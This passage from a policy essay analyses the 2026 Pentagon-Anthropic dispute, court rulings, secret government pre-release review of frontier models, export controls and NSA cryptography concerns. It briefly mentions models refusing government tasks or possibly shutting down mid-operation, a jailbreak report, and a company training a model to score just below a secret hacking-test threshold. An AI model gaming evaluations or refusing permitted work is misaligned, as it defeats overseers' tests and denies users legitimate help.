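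The Pentagon also worried about having to consult Anthropic during operations. Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would reasonably object to depending on a phone call to a supplier. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the break, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI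 keeping control over lawful military uses.

Michael also told Vincent and other reporters in September that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, because the supplier might have been a company whose models fell behind. This is a sound argument for buying from several companies, but it is not a reason to exclude Anthropic.

### Anthropic's case

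Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake would do. Language models can misjudge a situation in ways their makers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason to restrict its use, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum load. This argument could weaken as the models improve.

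Amodei gave Michael a different reason for the surveillance ban, saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency can lawfully buy location records or browsing histories from data brokers, for example, but until recently it had too few analysts to combine millions of them into profiles of individuals. A model can do that work cheaply, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it used to.

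The Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should update the law if it is out of date, and that nobody elected Amodei to do so. Anthropic answered that it could decline to sell, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The courts had to decide whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk for refusing its terms.

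### The two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier that might compromise its computer systems. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025. Because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
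|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Contracts it can cover | The Pentagon's | Potentially those of all federal agencies |
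| Safeguards | The Pentagon must tell Congress which milder measures it considered | The company gets notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent case can delay |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to guard against hidden sabotage, such as malicious code planted by a foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting stubbornly on a contract term.

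She also found that the government could no longer support its central factual claim against Anthropic. In his assessment, Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model stays unchanged until the Pentagon tests and approves a replacement. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But that risk applies to any AI supplier, so only the Pentagon's distrust still distinguished Anthropic from the others.

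The procedure was also defective. The Pentagon's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss milder measures.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the government had penalised the company without first giving it a fair hearing. She ruled against the designation, the president's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

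Lin's ruling is hardest to dispute on Hegseth's order to contractors, because the government conceded that no law authorised it, yet Hegseth never withdrew it. Government lawyers had already said that the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Her finding about motive is more open to argument. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised them at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which provoked the punishment. Lin relied on the language of the announcements, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

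### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

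The judges disagreed about whether section 4713 requires bad intent. Katsas and Rao held that it does not. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so an honest company that restricts its product can still be a supply chain risk. Their decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic.

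The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that models with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

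The majority also disagreed with Lin on the constitutional questions. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours regulating AI. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the competing dangers of military AI.

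Henderson read the same words in context and in light of the law's history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product, not merely at risk of doing so.

The text gives each side some support. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", which helps the majority and may explain some of the difference between the two courts. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and a general word in that position usually takes its meaning from the words before it. Henderson's practical objection is also serious, because almost every software licence forbids some uses. If openly stated limits can make a supplier a security risk, other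 suppliers are protected only by the Pentagon's own sense of what is reasonable.

Lin's findings seem to weaken the majority's point about refusals. The refusals she describes came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military used Claude Gov. Lin recorded that, apart from the argument over terms, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

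Michael said in September that Anthropic had shopped for a favourable court in San Francisco, and he expected the D.C. Circuit to be more "national security-oriented". The judges' appointments give his view some support. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

### The request for a rehearing

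The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain but free to sell to other agencies and to deal with defence contractors on other work. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

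Full appeals courts rarely rehear a case that a panel has decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will rehear this one, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they at least show that the full court doesn't always defer to the government. The petition for rehearing was still pending in late November.

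### The move to rival models

The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's products without waiting for the courts. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered all its offices to remove them within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. The Pentagon was slightly late, but in about six months it had replaced most of a system embedded in its own networks and its contractors' products.

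Michael told reporters that the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had good reason to praise the replacements because he had led the failed negotiations. Vincent also spoke to an official who pays for Claude at home and can finish work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. But the official mainly complained that GenAI.mil lacks features such as AI agents, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is best. Nobody has published the evidence needed to judge whether the military lost anything by switching.

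The government as a whole never broke completely with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. It briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. Officials who truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage their systems would hardly have given its newest model to the agency that guards the country's secrets. Relations stayed unsettled, however, and in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for a time.

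### What the break cost Anthropic

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon agreement, because it also sold to companies that work for the government. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

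The figure in the billions is a forecast that assumes all the measures stayed in force. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, but the company has not published accounts showing such a loss. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had both risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order of 26 March had blocked most of the measures after only four weeks. The actual cost so far is unknown, though the court's protection probably kept it well below the forecast. The damage to Anthropic's reputation could still matter when it sells shares to the public.

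### A quarrel within an elite, or with an outsider?

Under the tests drawn from Mills and Dahl, the break is evidence against a single elite that includes the heads of all the frontier firms. Anthropic gave up business rather than accept the government's terms, so the two sides' interests conflicted. They also did not decide together. Trump and Hegseth issued their orders on social media before Anthropic could contest them.

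Mills could answer that his elite was always an uneasy alliance, and that who takes part in its decisions matters more than whether they agree. Whether machines may kill without a human decision is as grave a question as any he named. For three months, a few officials and executives argued over it in private emails as a contract clause. Congress did not settle the question, and it heard from Hegseth only after he had acted. The dispute resembles the crisis over Dien Bien Phu. Mills cared less about who won that argument than about how few people took part in it.

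The speed of the replacement also gives Mills some support, because it shows that the military's tie to the AI industry can survive the loss of a major supplier. But it weakens the idea that the firms' leaders share in command. The government could hardly have replaced General Motors in six months in 1955, and Mills thought this kind of dependence led generals and executives to take part in one another's decisions. No chief executive of a frontier AI firm has that kind of hold on the Pentagon as long as the other firms accept the Pentagon's terms.

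It is harder to tell why the others accepted. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment. A company that signs after seeing a competitor punished may share the Pentagon's aims or may just be afraid. Google and xAI accepted the same condition for GenAI.mil before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, so fear of the designation can't explain their decisions. It may have influenced the May agreements, which came later.

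Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in a brief and an open letter. Many of these supporters had once held posts near the top of the hierarchies Mills described. If old ties between the military and business were enough to control policy, they should have helped Anthropic more. The people who still held such posts ignored these supporters, which fits Mills's claim that power belongs to the post and not to the person.

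The courts' record as an outside check on the executive branch is mixed. Lin struck down the widest measures, including a presidential order. But neither court required the Pentagon to accept limits on the lawful use of AI, and Lin let it change suppliers while the case went on. If Anthropic wins before the full D.C. Circuit, it may clear its name and regain the right to compete for defence work, but the Pentagon could still keep using the models that replaced Claude.

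## Government say over which AI models are released

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model it had bought. From June 2026, the executive branch also influenced whether frontier firms could release new models to anyone else. It did so mostly through private dealings with a few companies, and Congress passed no law for this purpose.

The change began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Before Anthropic announced it in April, the administration had opposed regulating AI. Trump revoked President Biden's mandatory review of powerful models on the day he returned to office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the new system closely resembles the old one.

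### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other agencies 60 days to act on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Their main task was to write a framework under which AI companies could show the government their best models before releasing them.

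The process begins with secret tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Pillsbury explains. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets. The company and the government also together choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model early.

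News reports generally described the 30 days as coming before public release. Two law firms, Pillsbury and Taft (in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*), place them before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than a month.

Formally, all of this is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

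The NSA's role is relevant to Mills's argument because the order gave a military officer a say over commercial products. The agency's director is usually a serving general or admiral, as Paul Nakasone of OpenAI's board was.

### Who shaped the order

A few weeks before signing the June order, Trump withdrew a stricter version when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive. The version he signed, without a public ceremony, was almost the same but shortened the review period from 90 days to 30.

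That comparison comes from a commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, who also called the order a significant loss for "the Sacks/accelerationist wing", the people around Trump who want as few limits on AI as possible, and a fairly major win for officials worried about safety. David Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in defence technology and co-chairs the president's science council, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If the commentator is right, Sacks's side may have won the shorter review period but lost the main argument. However, this is an outsider's inference from the text and doesn't establish what Sacks advised.

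The companies had some influence on the order's design, if only because they were already doing something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release since 2024, and other leading firms later joined them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Dean Ball, who has since moved to OpenAI, and Kevin Frazier suggested extending this practice instead of creating a new power. The order kept testing voluntary but added a threshold set in secret and applied by an intelligence agency.

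The industry as a whole probably did not want the government to have a say over releases. According to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), companies that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach were surprised, and some people in the industry missed Biden's style of regulation.

### The export controls on Claude

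On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been on sale for three days. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, and they became available again on 1 July.

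The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's rules also count releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company that serves the public online can't easily check every user's nationality, which is presumably why a ban on foreigners using the models meant that Americans lost access too. The act also exempts most of the department's export decisions from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court.

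Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. The department apparently acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had no formal test or agreed threshold to apply, and it disrupted customers everywhere by acting after the release. The article also objected that export law was not designed for this use. The government was defending its supply chain risk designation of Anthropic in court at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it feared the model or wanted to hurt the company.

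The government had a better case than this suggests. If the safeguards fail on a model that can break into computers, officials can't wait months for Congress to pass a law. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem. But an emergency explains only the speed of the decision, and the department could still have published a standard afterwards so that Anthropic's competitors would know what to avoid.

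### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working towards a general release as fast as it could. The company also said this process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

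OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, but RANE reports that the government vetted them. Records from a later lawsuit support RANE's account. They include emails to AI companies naming the partners "cleared" for early access to a model. The first record in the series dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release. The government says it drew the names from customer lists the companies had submitted, so the companies apparently proposed the names and officials approved them.

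No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that this influenced its decision. OpenAI said that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. These explanations could both be true, since a company can cooperate partly because it expects worse treatment if it refuses.

### The argument that this is licensing

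Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He wrote the think tank's analysis and a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In the analysis, he writes that the government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access and tells the company when it may release the model to the public. He argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does, and that the export controls on Claude serve as a threat to any company that declines to take part.

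People with quite different politics agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

The main legal objection is that the order can't create a mandatory licensing system. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump cited no law that would allow one, and the courts would probably stop any attempt to impose it. This objection matters less because the government can use export law instead, which courts find much harder to review. A company that ignores the voluntary framework breaks no rule, but the government may put its model under export controls the following week.

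The best evidence for Conner's argument appeared in December, when *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not name or count the models, so it's impossible to say how often the government has overruled a company.

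"Licensing" may be too strong a word for the present system. A normal licensing system has published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, and American courts would probably require all three if they regarded a model's output as speech. The present system has no known right of appeal. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A firm in Beijing can therefore publish an open model without the delay that OpenAI accepted.

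Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), by contrast, argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid sound foundations for oversight, but that Trump was wrong to leave it voluntary. This position is reasonable because a mandatory system would need a law, and Congress could write limits on the government's power into that law.

### A framework that nobody may read

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Conner's October article listed open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The second question concerns allies directly, since the European Commission had reached its own agreement with Anthropic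 on access to Mythos the day before Trump signed the order.

The White House was also privately agreeing on safety measures with the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while technology companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts going. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework.

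Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents in August and sued for them on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related scheme for sharing software weaknesses. In September the administration agreed to a process for producing documents, but on 30 October it declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

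The government had to supply an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document. Another 28 are messages about trusted partners. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identifies as its record on legal authority. The government argues that publication could gravely damage national security and would expose confidential business information and legal advice. It says it can't release even parts of the documents.

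The review that can delay a model is secret, but the administration has also made a public agreement with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

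### The NSA and the cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using a version of Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its encryption to prepare for quantum computers.

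According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google later told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption in everyday use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, the New York Times reported on 3 December. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request for a pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

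The public heard first from the government, on 2 December, and the message was confusing. The NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the weakness is serious but nobody can yet exploit it. Even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

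In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, they said, and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They defended their testing and announced no pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

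The companies seem to have politely refused half of the NSA's request in public. They tightened control over who could see the findings, as the agency wanted, but still argued for continuing the research. They may have agreed to more in private. The White House promoted their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who wrote that "cooperation among these companies and the federal government is essential". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as coordinated to avoid a repeat of the earlier confusion.

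### Whether the secrecy is justified

The cryptography findings are the best argument for secrecy. A weakness in encryption is most dangerous between the day attackers learn of it and the day everyone has replaced the faulty method. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer. Publishing the attack method now would help attackers far more than defenders.

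The government also has good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a foreign agency would learn what the United States can detect, and a company could train a model to score just below the threshold. Spies could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to choose their targets. VandeHei, who had seen more of the process than most reporters, called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

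These reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. A foreign spy would learn very little from an explanation of how a company applies, who decides, how long the process takes and which law allows it. The commentator who assessed Sacks's part also objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people who build the models can't learn the rules for releasing them. Some critics would accept a secret test if the procedure around it were sound. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* allows for a classified trigger, but recommends that the government add checks on how a company releases a model and on changes made after training.

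The more serious worry is favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers may have them, and that this administration has punished AI firms before. Conner imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that delays a release by a rival of a company in which the president's family has invested. Neither writer offers evidence that this has happened, but the partner lists are secret, so outsiders could not find out if it did.

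The secrecy is also politically convenient for a president who says he opposes regulating AI. VandeHei found it unclear why the administration hides how much it intervenes, but this is a plausible reason.

### Who took part in each decision

| Decision | Who proposed it | Who could refuse | Who was absent | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | The White House | Trump, who withdrew the first version | Congress as a body | The full text of the order |
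| Export controls on Claude | The Commerce Department, apparently after Amazon's report | Nobody outside the government | Congress and Anthropic's customers | The action, but no standard behind it |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | The government | OpenAI, at some risk | Customers left off the list | OpenAI's account of the request |
| Framework of August | Agencies acting on Trump's order | Companies, at least formally | Congress and independent experts | That it existed |
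| Pause in cryptography research | The NSA | The companies, which announced no pause | Most users of the encryption; Congress's part is unknown | Nothing for weeks, then conflicting warnings |

A handful of people made each of these decisions without a vote in Congress, which fits Mills's account well. But most of them were not joint decisions by officials and executives. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the request it received, and it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Executives learned of a new policy from its effect on their own products, which would be unlikely if they shared command with officials.

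The disclosure of the cryptography findings is closer to what Mills meant by a power elite. The security of the internet is a matter of national consequence, and a few company leaders and intelligence officials decided among themselves what everyone else would be told about it. The companies also had more power than Anthropic did in February. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another company's model, but the NSA could not get these findings from an ordinary supplier or undo the researchers' knowledge of them.

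## Congress, auditors and employees as checks

The courts struck down some of the government's measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to insist on its terms. Employees, auditors and Congress have also tried to restrain the military's use of AI, or how the Pentagon buys it. Mills expected groups like these to prevail on smaller matters and to have no say over the largest ones.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

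In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, which the military first used to monitor the Islamic State group. They wanted Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war.

The employees got much of what they asked for. Google did not renew the contract, and it pledged not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Sheera Frenkel, a New York Times reporter, told KQED that employees at smaller technology companies noticed, and that Meta and OpenAI also adopted terms that kept their AI out of defence systems. Google's pledge lasted about seven years, until 2025, but the company joined a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract in the meantime. Vanessa Moran, who left Google in August 2025, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the company's turn towards military work had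 made her "despondent".

Maven grew without Google as other suppliers carried on the work, and it is now a permanent programme with its own funding in the defence budget. According to Toh and Ayoub, the military has used tools developed under Maven to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the main system through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024. The work also continued in 2026, when the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models.

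The protest therefore changed which companies built Maven, but not whether the military got it. That still mattered to engineers who did not want to build it themselves. The protest may also have delayed Maven, but nobody has published an estimate of how long.

### The open letter of 2026

Google's staff tried again in February 2026, this time with employees of OpenAI. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared the day before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The signatories asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

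The letter had just over 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of those signers gave their names. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later reported nearly 1,000 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI. Most of the signatures probably came after OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February.

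More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position. They wanted the same two limits on Gemini, The Decoder reported. Google signed its own classified-network agreement in May.

The employees who signed in 2026 had a harder task than the Google employees who protested in 2018. Google could satisfy its staff by giving up one contract. The 2026 signers needed two competitors to refuse the same customer at the same time, although either company could win business by giving in first. Even if both had refused, the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI, which had already accepted its terms.

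Employees may have had more effect on the terms of OpenAI's deal. On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. The company wanted to keep its models in the cloud, have researchers with security clearances track their use, and keep improving its monitoring, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Axios wrote that the Pentagon might reject these ideas on the grounds that they gave a private company too much influence. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted the cloud restriction and the cleared staff, and the two sides tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later.

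OpenAI had earlier spent months considering whether its employees would accept work on GenAI.mil, so it presumably took their views into account here too. But the public was also criticising the company, and the effects of the two pressures are hard to separate. The changes did not satisfy everyone at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, citing surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Other OpenAI employees are backing the Guardrails Alliance, a new political action committee that campaigns for stronger regulation of AI.

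### What the auditors could not count

In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined the department's Other Transaction agreements and found that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth, or which had moved from prototype to production. The Pentagon later used this kind of agreement to hire OpenAI and Google. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the department still lacked reliable data on these agreements.

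Without a reliable list of which prototypes went into production, nobody can check whether these agreements deliver equipment faster than ordinary contracts, as the Pentagon intends. Auditors also cannot easily look for the "sweetheart deals" that Frank Kendall warned about.

The public sees even less. The Pentagon sends Congress a list of the agreements each year, but nobody publishes it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the agreements are not accessible through USAspending, the government website where people usually look up federal contracts. Some, including OpenAI's, appear in commercial databases, which give sums and dates but not the terms. The Intercept had to sue to get the text of the AI firms' contracts. Companies can have commercial secrets removed before the government releases anything, and the Pentagon can withhold whatever it classifies.

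Toh and Ayoub found similar gaps in what the Pentagon discloses about AI in general. Its inventories of AI systems are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data from its suppliers to monitor systems the suppliers own. The department has also sharply cut its offices for testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

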